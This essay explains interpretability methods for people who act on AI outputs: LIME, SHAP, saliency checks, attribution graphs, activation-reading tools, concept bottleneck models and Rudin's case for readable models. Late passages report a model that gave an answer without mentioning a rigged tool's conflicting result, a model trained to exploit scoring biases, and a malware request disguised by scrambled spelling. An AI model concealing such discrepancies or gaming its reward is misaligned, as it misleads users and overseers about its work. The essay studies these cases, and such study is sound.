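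Now suppose the patient doesn't have pneumonia and the shadow is a scar from an old infection. If the doctor only checks that the shadow exists, she will believe the explanation and accept a wrong diagnosis. If she also compares the image with last year's X-ray and finds the same shadow, she has good reason to reject the diagnosis. But she will conclude that the model mistakes scars for pneumonia and watch for scars in future, while the real fault affects every patient from that hospital.

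A faithful explanation would show that the model relied on the hospital's name. The doctor would then know that the diagnosis contains no information about this patient's lungs. But she still wouldn't know whether he has pneumonia, and if he does, doing the opposite of what the model advised would send a sick patient home. She has to read the X-ray herself, and a shadow marked on it may help her do that more than knowing how the model reached its diagnosis.

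The explainer's usefulness depends on how often it marks a shadow when the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose 80% of the X-rays with the hospital's name come from patients with pneumonia, and the doctor accepts the diagnosis whenever the explainer marks a shadow and rejects it otherwise.

| Shadow marked in patients with pneumonia | Shadow marked in patients without it | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
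| 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 95% | 60% | 84% |
| 95% | 10% | 94% |

The first two columns are *a* and *b* from the earlier arithmetic. The explanation is equally unfaithful in all three rows. An explainer that always finds a shadow to mark leaves the doctor with only the model's own accuracy, however convincing the shadows are. One that usually finds nothing in patients without pneumonia helps her a great deal, because the lack of a marked shadow is a sign that the diagnosis may be wrong. The doctor can also lower *b* herself by judging whether each marked shadow looks like pneumonia, which she can do without knowing how the model works.

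Unfaithful evidence can be useful when the operator can check it independently, when it turns up less often for wrong outputs than for right ones, and when it is relevant to the decision she is making. The shadow helps her decide whether to treat this patient, but it doesn't help her predict whether the model will be right about the next one.

Suppose the hospital opens a screening clinic where only 5% of patients have pneumonia, and prints the same name on the X-rays. The model now outputs "pneumonia" for everyone who comes in. With the explainer from the middle row, the chance that a patient with a marked shadow has pneumonia is

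0.05 × 0.95 / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.60) ≈ 0.08

or about one in 13. At the main hospital the same calculation gives 86%, so a doctor who moves from there to the clinic has good reason, from experience, to trust the marked shadows. Nothing in the explanations would tell her that this experience no longer applies. If even one of them had mentioned the name in the corner, she could have worked out that the model would fail at the clinic before it saw its first patient there.

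## Replaying the internals of a learned model

MYCIN could usefully replay its reasoning because its steps were rules a doctor could read. A neural network, the kind of learned model behind most image classifiers and chatbots, also works in definite steps. A computer can list every step faithfully, but the list would be of no use to an operator.

Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. In a common design, it passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. With inputs of 0.8 and 0.3 and weights of 0.5 and −1, a unit calculates 0.4 − 0.3 and passes on 0.1. A full replay would contain millions or billions of lines like this. A doctor can dispute MYCIN's statement that an organism is round, but she would find no errors in these lines, because the arithmetic is correct even when the diagnosis is wrong. In the pneumonia model, the hospital's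 name would enter the calculation as thousands of pixel values, with nothing to show that they form a name.

Labelling the units doesn't solve this, because a single unit often responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*, 2025). For years, most researchers measured how a network's output depends on its input instead of examining its internals. This produces an attribution, which scores each input feature by how much it contributed to the output.

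### Fitting a simple formula around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near a single case. For a text classifier, it works like this:

1. List the words in the text, and mark each as present (1) or removed (0).
2. Make many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words removed.
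3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give copies that resemble the original more weight.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the model's output from the words present, using no more than a set number of words.

The formula's coefficients are the explanation. LIME chooses them to minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f(z) is the model's output for an altered copy z, and g(z′) is the formula's prediction from the list of words present. D is the distance between the copy and the original x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of removing words.

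Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of messages kept back from training, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Relying on the hospital's name is the same kind of fault, and LIME could expose it too, because greying out the name would change the diagnosis.

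LIME can only find effects that involve the parts it removes. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues note that no selection of patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. A linear formula may also fit badly even near the case being explained, though LIME can measure the fit and show it to the user. The random copies add some uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook it.

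"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, reports experiments in which non-experts using LIME could pick which of two classifiers would work better on new data. An operator with one patient and one diagnosis has to decide instead whether to act on that diagnosis.

### Dividing the credit

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their scores from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. Their method, SHAP, treats the features as players and the model's output as the winnings. The score of feature *i* is

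φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where F is the set of all features and the sum covers every set S that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is the change in output when *i* joins the features in S. The first bracket weights that change so that φᵢ is the average over every order in which the features could arrive.

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk from two findings, A and B. It outputs 0.1 with neither, 0.3 with A alone, 0.1 with B alone and 0.7 with both.

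| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, then B | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.2. These scores and the starting value of 0.1 add up to the output of 0.7. Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values have this property and two others: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. With 20 features there are over a million combinations, so programs usually estimate the scores from a sample of them.

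A doctor who sees these scores can correctly conclude that the two findings together raised the output by 0.6 and that A gets the larger share under this rule. She would be wrong to conclude that the output would fall by 0.2 without B, because it would fall by 0.4, to 0.3. She would also be wrong to conclude that B raises the output by itself.

This matters if she learns that the laboratory made a mistake and the patient doesn't have B. Another model might output 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7 for the same four combinations, which also gives A a score of 0.4 and B a score of 0.2. Without B, the first model outputs 0.3 and the second 0.5. If she treats patients above 0.4, she should treat this patient under the second model but not under the first. She can't tell which case applies from the scores, because they are identical, but she can find out by running her model again without B.

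Shapley values describe how a model's output depends on its inputs, even if the model is badly trained. So the scores also don't show that B causes the disease or that 0.7 is a good estimate.

LIME can give different scores for the same model, depending on how it weights the four copies of the patient's record. If it puts almost no weight on the copy with both findings removed, its formula fits the other three outputs and scores A at 0.6 and B at 0.4. The output falls by these amounts when A or B alone is removed from this patient's record, so here the scores are what the doctor asked for. If LIME weights all four copies equally, the scores are 0.4 and 0.2. The weights depend on σ, which somebody chose, and an operator who doesn't know that choice can't tell what the scores mean.

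Both methods also need a definition of an absent feature. Most models can't run with an input missing, so Lundberg and Lee define the output without a feature as the model's average output given the features that remain. Suppose the hospital that prints its name on X-rays also has a scanner that leaves a dark border, and the two always appear together, in half of the images. The model outputs 1 if the name is present and 0 otherwise. The output can then be predicted equally well from the border or the name, so each scores 0.25, although covering the border wouldn't change the output. To simplify the calculation, programs often assume that features are independent. The name then correctly gets 0.5 and the border gets 0, but the calculation uses combinations that never occur in the data, such as a border without a name.

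### Tests of attribution

For images, an attribution is often a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most. Many saliency methods start from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a test of whether such a map depends on what the model has learned. The test replaces the model's trained weights with random ones, either layer by layer or all at once, and compares the maps before and after. If a map hardly changes, it can't be describing what the model learned.

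In another test, researchers trained a model on the same images with shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), they found that some methods, including guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the model's parameters or its training data. The maps these methods produce can still look convincing, as the output of an edge detector can. A map that traced the ribs and the outline of the heart would seem sensible to a doctor even if the model had learned nothing.

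Other researchers have narrowed this result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, of the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the check's outcome depends on the data. It used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, so the right area to highlight was known. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient method both passed this version of the test. A method that fails the original check may therefore still be useful for some tasks.

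Passing the check also proves little, because a method that turned the weights into random speckle would pass easily. Researchers still use it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to HiT, an image classifier designed for people to interpret patch by patch, and found that its maps changed a great deal when the weights were random. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses, but the test can't establish that.

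Methods also contradict one another. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% of them had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) notes that practitioners then have little evidence about which explanation to trust, if any, and proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more. That would spare operators some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. In the two-finding example, LIME and SHAP disagree even though neither is wrong, because they measure different things.

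In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) proved a more general limit for methods that, like SHAP, are both complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and linear means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. If a class of models is flexible enough, it contains a model that combines any given set of scores with any given behaviour near the case. Anyone who infers the model's behaviour near the case from the scores alone may therefore do no better than guessing.

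When a model has a single input, SHAP's score for that input is the model's output minus its average output. If a model predicts a risk of 0.7 at a patient's current dose and 0.3 on average, the dose scores 0.4. The score is the same whether the predicted risk is rising with the dose at that point or has already peaked and is falling. A doctor who sees the large positive score might cut the dose, which in the second case would raise the predicted risk.

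The theorem shows that misleading models exist, but not that training often produces them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) stresses that the proof assumes complicated functions, but claims that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions when a group of features is correlated. It suggests scoring groups instead. In the two-finding example, the explanation could report 0.2 for A alone, 0 for B alone and a further 0.4 for the pair. The doctor could then work out all four outputs. But the number of possible groups grows as fast as the number of combinations, so somebody has to choose which groups to show.

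### Tracing steps inside a language model

Researchers have more recently tried to recover intermediate steps. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every layer of the network produces an activation, a long list of numbers that later layers use. Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, built attribution graphs to show how information passes through these layers to produce one output token.

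Researchers train a second network to imitate part of the original, using features, only about a hundred of which are active at any token. Many of these features respond to something people can recognise, and researchers label them by looking at texts that activate them. For a particular prompt, they calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one by multiplying its activation by the weight of the connection. They then remove the features and connections that have little influence on the output.

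In one example, the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model continues with "DAG". Simplified, the graph looks like this:

```
Digital    →  say "D" first   ┐
Analytics  →  say "A" second  ┼→  say "DAG"  →  DAG
Group      →  say "G" third   ┘
```

This is much closer to MYCIN's history tree than a list of scores is, because its intermediate steps have names. But people choose those names and can get them wrong. While studying how models add, the researchers at first thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it represented only the sum of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9.

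The graph describes the imitation, which may work differently from the original model. Run by itself, the largest imitation of a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, excluding prompts that the original got wrong or was very confident about. To study a single prompt, the researchers add corrections for everything the imitation misses. These corrections guarantee that the outputs match exactly, so the match doesn't show that the steps in the graph are right. The graph includes the corrections as error nodes but doesn't explain where they come from. In one example graph, about 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node.

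A better test is to change a feature in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature. When the researchers made the same changes in the imitation and the original, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers. These figures measure influence and agreement, not the share of the model's behaviour that the graphs explain.

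On some prompts the graphs explain almost nothing. When asked a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the model answers "B", and the graph traces this mainly to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". The graph leaves out how the model picked 1945, because the method does not explain attention, which determines which earlier tokens the model draws on. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes. The graphs also show only active features, so they omit any that were suppressed. An operator worried about invented answers would want to see those, because Ameisen and colleagues found that a model may invent an answer when something suppresses its "can't answer" features.

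Size is another obstacle. A graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections even after the method has removed the minor ones. Cutting one graph from 236 nodes to 27 reduced the share of important inputs it accounted for from 87% to 58%. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) let anyone produce graphs for several open models, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that reading one takes considerable time and effort. A doctor or loan officer with a case to decide may not have that time.

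### Putting activations into words

A list of words is easier to read than a graph. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, now or later. They measure how a small change to an activation *h* at one layer affects the final layer at the same token and all later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

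J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

The lens multiplies an activation by an averaged matrix and applies the model's usual last step to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The averaging is meant to separate the tokens the model is generally disposed to produce from those it happens to produce in one context. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

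Researchers tested the lens by changing the activations it reads. When they suppressed these activations, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. The lens also listed the words "secretly" and "trick" for a model that others had trained to write malicious code. An outside article, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an open model.

The lens doesn't capture most of what the model represents. It covers only single-token concepts, and its word lists are mostly unreadable for roughly the first third of the layers. The lists also don't show how the words relate. If "infection" appeared while a model was assessing a patient, a doctor couldn't tell whether the model had considered an infection and ruled it out.

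Full sentences could express that difference. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. They report that these oracles match or beat earlier methods on auditing benchmarks. An operator could ask whether the model had considered an infection, but the wording of the question can influence the answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to detect particular concepts, so a "no" doesn't prove that the concept was absent. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

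Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for a question. One language model turns an activation into a short description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation ĥ close to the original *h*. The researchers report the share of variance explained:

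1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the description is true. Suppose the first model always writes "cats" for texts about dogs and "cars" for recipes. The second can learn this code and rebuild both activations perfectly from false descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the descriptions carries most of the information. But translating "cats" as "chats" preserves the error, so this test can't detect descriptions that are false in a consistent way.

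Training a natural language autoencoder normally begins with descriptions written by Claude. An experiment in *how robust are natural language autoencoders* began with deliberately false descriptions from Claude instead. The resulting autoencoder scored 0.68, against 0.70 for the normal version, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The normal version did poorly too, with only 7.6% of its claims plausible by the end of training. Both used a small, fairly old model. For the autoencoder that Anthropic trained on Claude Opus 4.6, the same article gives 64% for claims about the general theme of a text and 24% for claims about details.

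These figures concern claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check. People use the method to learn what the model was computing, and claims about that are harder to check. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether reconstruction could separate true descriptions from false ones. The true description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When compared with fluent descriptions that changed one to four claims, it scored higher only 56% to 64% of the time, and guessing would be right half the time. An operator reading a convincing description with one false detail would get very little help from the score.

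Some researchers want to change the training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reward a description for fitting the range of activations compatible with it, instead of one best guess. In their tests on three model families, this slowed the growth of false claims during training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description separately, which is closer to what an operator needs, since she may act on only one of them.

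The descriptions capture some of what drives the output. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description and changed related words too. They then steered the model using the difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions, which worked about half the time. They also treat a claim as more credible if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens, since recurring claims were more often true.

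In the main practical test, an auditing agent, itself a language model, used the autoencoder to find out why another model was misbehaving. That model's developers had trained it to exploit biases in how its answers were scored. Agents with the autoencoder could identify this cause without access to the training data, though they did not find significantly more of the individual bad habits than agents without it. The test doesn't measure how well an operator would do with the autoencoder's descriptions. She usually has one output and a few minutes, whereas an auditor can spend hours on a model and follow up false leads.

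One of their case studies is closer to an operator's situation. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The user would have got the right answer but could easily have believed that the tool had confirmed it. Seeing the tool's output would have corrected that belief without either explanation, but the model's instructions described that output as hidden from users.

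## Giving learned models concepts their users know

Researchers have to guess what an activation represents because nothing in training tied it to a concept people use. Developers can avoid some of this guesswork by deciding beforehand what certain numbers inside a model will represent. A typical learned model has no domain model like XPLAIN's, but people can still supply parts of one, such as the names of the signs radiologists look for.

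### Predicting concepts first

A concept bottleneck model predicts a set of named concepts from the input, and then predicts the output from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as two functions:

ŷ = f(g(x))

Here g turns the input x into concept values, and f computes the output ŷ from those values alone.

Their main example grades osteoarthritis of the knee from X-rays, on a scale from 0 to 3. The ten concepts describe bone spurs, hardened bone and narrowing of the joint space in different parts of the knee. Radiologists had recorded these signs for the training images, so g could learn to match their readings. Koh and colleagues trained f and g separately, one after the other, or jointly. Joint training minimises

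error of the output + λ · (sum of the errors of the concepts)

so a small λ lets the model neglect the concepts if that improves the output.

Using the concepts did not reduce accuracy here. The bottleneck models' typical error was between 0.42 and 0.44 grades, against 0.44 for a standard network. Accuracy did fall on a task with 200 bird species and 112 concepts such as wing colour, where the bottleneck models misidentified 20% to 24% of the photographs, against 17.5% for the standard network.

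Suppose the model reports a bone spur and a high grade, and the radiologist sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image. She can set that concept to zero and have the model recompute the grade from the corrected concepts. If the grade hardly changes, she learns that the spur wasn't the reason it was high. She can't do this with a list of attributions, which scores pixels and gives her nothing to correct.

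Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's concept values with the ones radiologists had recorded. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But no radiologist took part in the simulation, so it left out any mistakes a radiologist might make in correcting the model. The researchers also fixed the order of corrections in advance, by measuring on other X-rays which ones helped most, whereas a radiologist would have to decide what to check.

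The concepts determine the output, as the facts in XPLAIN's domain model did. But people wrote XPLAIN's causal links, whereas the model learns the link between a bone spur and a grade from data. This matters little for the knee, because radiologists use these signs to assign the grade, so the grade's definition is enough to justify the link. In other tasks, f may rely on a concept that only accompanies the condition. Koh and colleagues imagine a model that predicts arthritis from swelling. A doctor would learn that swelling counted towards the grade, but not whether swelling causes arthritis.

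The step from pixels to concepts also remains a black box. A model could still rely on a hospital's name in the corner of an X-ray, reporting fluid in the lungs whenever the name appeared. The doctor wouldn't find out why the model reported fluid, but she could look at the lungs on the X-ray and see that there was none.

### Leakage

A concept score can carry information that the concept's name does not convey, which researchers call leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. One of its concepts is tumour grade, which is how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but no concept covers that. During training, the model may learn to store clues about spread in the grade score.

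Suppose these four kinds of patient are equally common, and a score above 0.5 means a high grade:

| Patient | Score for "high grade" | Treatment for spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low grade, no spread | 0.1 | no |
| Low grade, spread | 0.4 | yes |
| High grade, no spread | 0.6 | no |
| High grade, spread | 0.9 | yes |

The model gets every grade right, so a test of concept accuracy finds no errors. A doctor looks at the third patient's biopsy, agrees that the grade is high, and sets the score to 1 to confirm it. The second function has learned that a score near 0.9 means spread, so this correct entry makes it recommend a treatment the patient doesn't need.

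Parisini and colleagues measure leakage for a concept as

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

where I(ĉ; y) is the number of bits that the model's score ĉ provides about the correct output y, I(c; y) is the same for the true concept c, and H(y) is the entropy of the output. In the table, the true grade provides no information about the treatment and the score reveals it completely. The output has an entropy of 1 bit, so the leakage is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the maximum.

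Accuracy figures can fail to show this in real models too. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on the same artificial data. Both got over 99% of the concepts and about 99% of the outputs right. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true values, one model did as well as a classifier trained on the true concepts, and the other fell 30 percentage points short.

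Leakage grew when training put little weight on the concepts, when f was too simple for the task, and when the scores could contain information beyond the concept itself. Missing concepts also increased it in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The concept embedding model is an extreme case, representing each concept by a list of numbers instead of one score. Parisini and colleagues cite an experiment in which such models identified birds about as accurately after researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts, so the models must have relied little on the named concepts.

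Developers can prevent leakage by training the two functions separately and rounding every concept to yes or no before f receives it. But the model then loses any information the concepts leave out. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that this loss is too great, since developers can rarely list every concept a task needs. With only 22 bird concepts, a model with very little leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A model that used 500 unnamed numbers as well as the 22 concepts identified 73.3%.

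Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information stays separate from the part of the model that a correction changes. To encourage this, he penalizes the model during training for wrong outputs after the true concepts have been inserted. Correcting concepts then improved the leaky model's accuracy too. He also compared the five inputs that mattered most to each model for each species. On average, the leaky model shared 4.31 of them with the low-leakage model, while two low-leakage models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45. He sees no reason to call the leaky model less interpretable.

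The comparison of the top five inputs is weaker evidence than it looks, because hundreds of small contributions can outweigh five large ones. The leaky model's extra accuracy must have come from something other than the 22 concepts, and an operator can't see what. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions either if concepts are missing. Such a model would omit relevant facts about the bird, but its output would still depend only on the concepts it shows the operator.

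This difference matters when the operator has information of her own. Suppose the cancer doctor has a body scan showing that the cancer has spread. If the model is leak-free, she knows its recommendation doesn't account for spread, so she can factor in the scan herself. She can't do this reliably with a leaky model, because its recommendation may already reflect the spread. The leaky model is the better choice if she has no other information and only wants the most likely answer.

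### Where the concepts come from

Someone has to label every concept in every training example. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, point out that labeling *m* concepts multiplies the cost of annotation by *m*. Of the 123 papers they reviewed, 72 used the same collection of bird photographs, in which some concept labels are wrong or missing. Much of what researchers know about these models therefore comes from a task where correcting a concept has little practical purpose.

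Many developers now ask a language model to propose the concepts and use another model to detect them in images. This saves labour, but Espinosa Zarlenga notes that the resulting models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. Leakage also remains a problem. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates it with a model that stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helps it predict "male".

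*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the list of scores with a written caption. One model writes the caption for the image, and a text classifier predicts the label from it. The two are trained separately, which is meant to stop the first model from learning a code that the classifier can read but people can't. In *Chat-CBM* (2025), a language model predicts the label from the concepts, and users can correct, add or remove concepts in ordinary words. This makes corrections easier, but the language model may also use knowledge that isn't among the concepts.

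Researchers have only recently begun to design language models around concepts, according to *From Found to Designed* (2026). The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off as in image models, since the bottleneck may discard information that the task needs. The largest attempt so far may be Steerling, a language model with over 100,000 concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents it and sets a goal of millions. A larger vocabulary should reduce leakage, but no operator can check 100,000 concepts, so somebody has to select the few that mattered for her case.

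For a narrow decision, developers can keep the list short and write the second function by hand. Skirzyński and colleagues describe systems in which a language model answers fixed questions about an input and a developer's rule turns the answers into a decision. These systems resemble expert systems, except that a learned model fills in the facts. A handwritten rule can't learn to exploit hidden signals in the answers, and the developer can record the reason for the rule.

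Errors in the answers still add up. Skirzyński and colleagues use a completed Sudoku grid as an example, which is valid only if all 27 of its rows, columns and blocks are. If a model misjudges each of these independently at a rate ε, it rejects a valid grid with probability

1 − (1 − ε)²⁷

At an error rate of 1%, that is about 24%. The operator can at least see which row the model flagged and check it.

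### Similar cases

Doctors also justify a diagnosis by comparing the patient with earlier ones. A prototype network makes its predictions in this way. The version that Rudin (2018) describes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* picks out parts of training images as prototypes for each class, for example the head or the throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. For a new photograph, it looks for parts that resemble the prototypes and calculates

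score of a class = Σ weight of prototype · similarity to prototype

The network outputs the class with the highest score. The explanation shows the matched parts side by side, and it is faithful in that the similarities between these parts are the terms summed to produce the score. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were built from.

This approach needs no concept labels, but it recovers less of a domain model. The prototypes determine the output, but nothing explains why a striped head indicates this species, so the operator has to supply that knowledge herself. She can also see which two patches the network counted as similar but not in what respect, so she may mistake a match in colour for a match in shape. She could still recognise some faults without further explanation, such as a match based on the hospital's name in a chest X-ray.

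A program could also search for similar past patients after an ordinary network has made its diagnosis. Those cases may help a doctor who can read the old records, but they don't show that the network used them.

In both versions, the number of prototypes or cases must be small enough for people to read them. PRISM, a system discussed in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, therefore builds each prediction from a sparse mixture of prototypes, each tied to a group of related training examples.

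### A causal model beside a learned policy

Concepts and cases don't explain what an action is supposed to achieve. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) tried to explain the purpose of actions chosen by a program that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, train armies and attack each other. The program had learned a policy, a way of choosing an action in each situation, by trial and error. The policy contained no description of how the game works.

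The researchers drew a causal graph by hand. Part of it looks like this:

```
build supply depot  →  supply depots  ┐
                                      ┼→  own units  →  enemy units and buildings destroyed
build barracks      →  barracks       ┘
```

They specified only the direction of each arrow. Regression on the program's recorded games then estimated how strongly each action affects each quantity.

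To answer "why?", the explainer follows the arrows from the action to the goal and reports the first and last steps. To answer "why not?", it compares the chain for the chosen action with the chain for the alternative. In the published example, a user asks why the program built a supply depot instead of barracks. The program has one depot, and the equations estimate that it should have three before barracks become the better choice. The explainer answers that the program built the depot to have more supply depots, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

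Unlike XPLAIN's programs, the policy doesn't depend on the causal model, so deleting an arrow from the model would change the explanation but not how the program plays. If training had left the program with a useless habit of building depots, the explanation would still connect the depots to victory. Madumal and colleagues checked the fit by using the equations to predict the program's next action. The predictions were right up to 95% of the time in StarCraft, but only 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot.

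They also tested the explanations on 120 people recruited online, divided evenly into four groups. Participants watched five short clips and could ask why the program did or didn't take an action. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the program's next move. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
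| --- | --- |
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables that an action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The causal group did significantly better than the group with no explanations (p = 0.006) and the group that saw only relevant variables (p = 0.034). The more detailed version was not significantly better than no explanation. If only correct answers count, the causal group predicted about 5.5 of the 8 moves and the group without explanations predicted 4.2. Trust ratings did not differ significantly.

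A causal commentary can help people predict what a program will do even if the program's policy doesn't use the commentary. The study did not ask participants whether a move was good, which an operator has to judge. Someone who correctly predicts a bad move may have learned to expect it without recognizing that it is bad.

Madumal and colleagues call the handmade graph a weakness. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) presents a method that learns the graph from data instead. An expert no longer has to draw the graph, but there is also no longer any assurance that an expert has approved its arrows.

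### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin thinks that developers should not attach explanations to black boxes at all when the stakes are high, as in bail or medical decisions. They should use models that people can read directly. Her best-known example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

```
if       age 18–20 and male                     → arrest
else if  age 21–23 and 2–3 prior offences       → arrest
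else if  more than 3 prior offences             → arrest
else                                            → no arrest
```

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. It minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ · number of rules

With λ at 0.01, another rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place.

Rudin first argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate. On the Florida data, the three rules had similar error rates to COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses over 130 factors and that American courts consult. In her work on New York's power grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data, and the team gained more from being able to read the results and correct the data. She also argues more generally that if many different models fit a limited dataset almost equally well, at least one of them is probably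 simple.

That reason makes simple models likely where many good models exist, but it doesn't show how often this happens, and Rudin presents it as a theory. Her evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful features, such as age and prior offences. For images, she relies on prototype networks. Koh's and Espinosa Zarlenga's results on birds show that requiring named concepts can reduce accuracy, slightly with 112 concepts and greatly with 22. Text is harder still, because a language model's task may involve almost any concept.

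Her second premise is that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would reproduce the model and make it unnecessary. This is true of explanations that try to imitate the whole model. But a narrower claim, such as that covering the hospital's name changes the diagnosis, can be entirely true without replacing the model.

Rudin adds that even a correct explanation may leave out too much. She shows saliency maps that highlight nearly the same parts of a photograph as evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute". But she also mentions a real network that relied on the word "portable" printed on X-rays, and says that even an explanation of the black box would have exposed the fault. So by her own account, such explanations are useful at least for finding faults.

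The next premise is about information the model lacks. COMPAS doesn't use the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who read the three rules would see the omission at once. This is her most persuasive point for operators, who often have information the system never received. It also counts against leaky concept models, which can look just as readable while using information they don't show.

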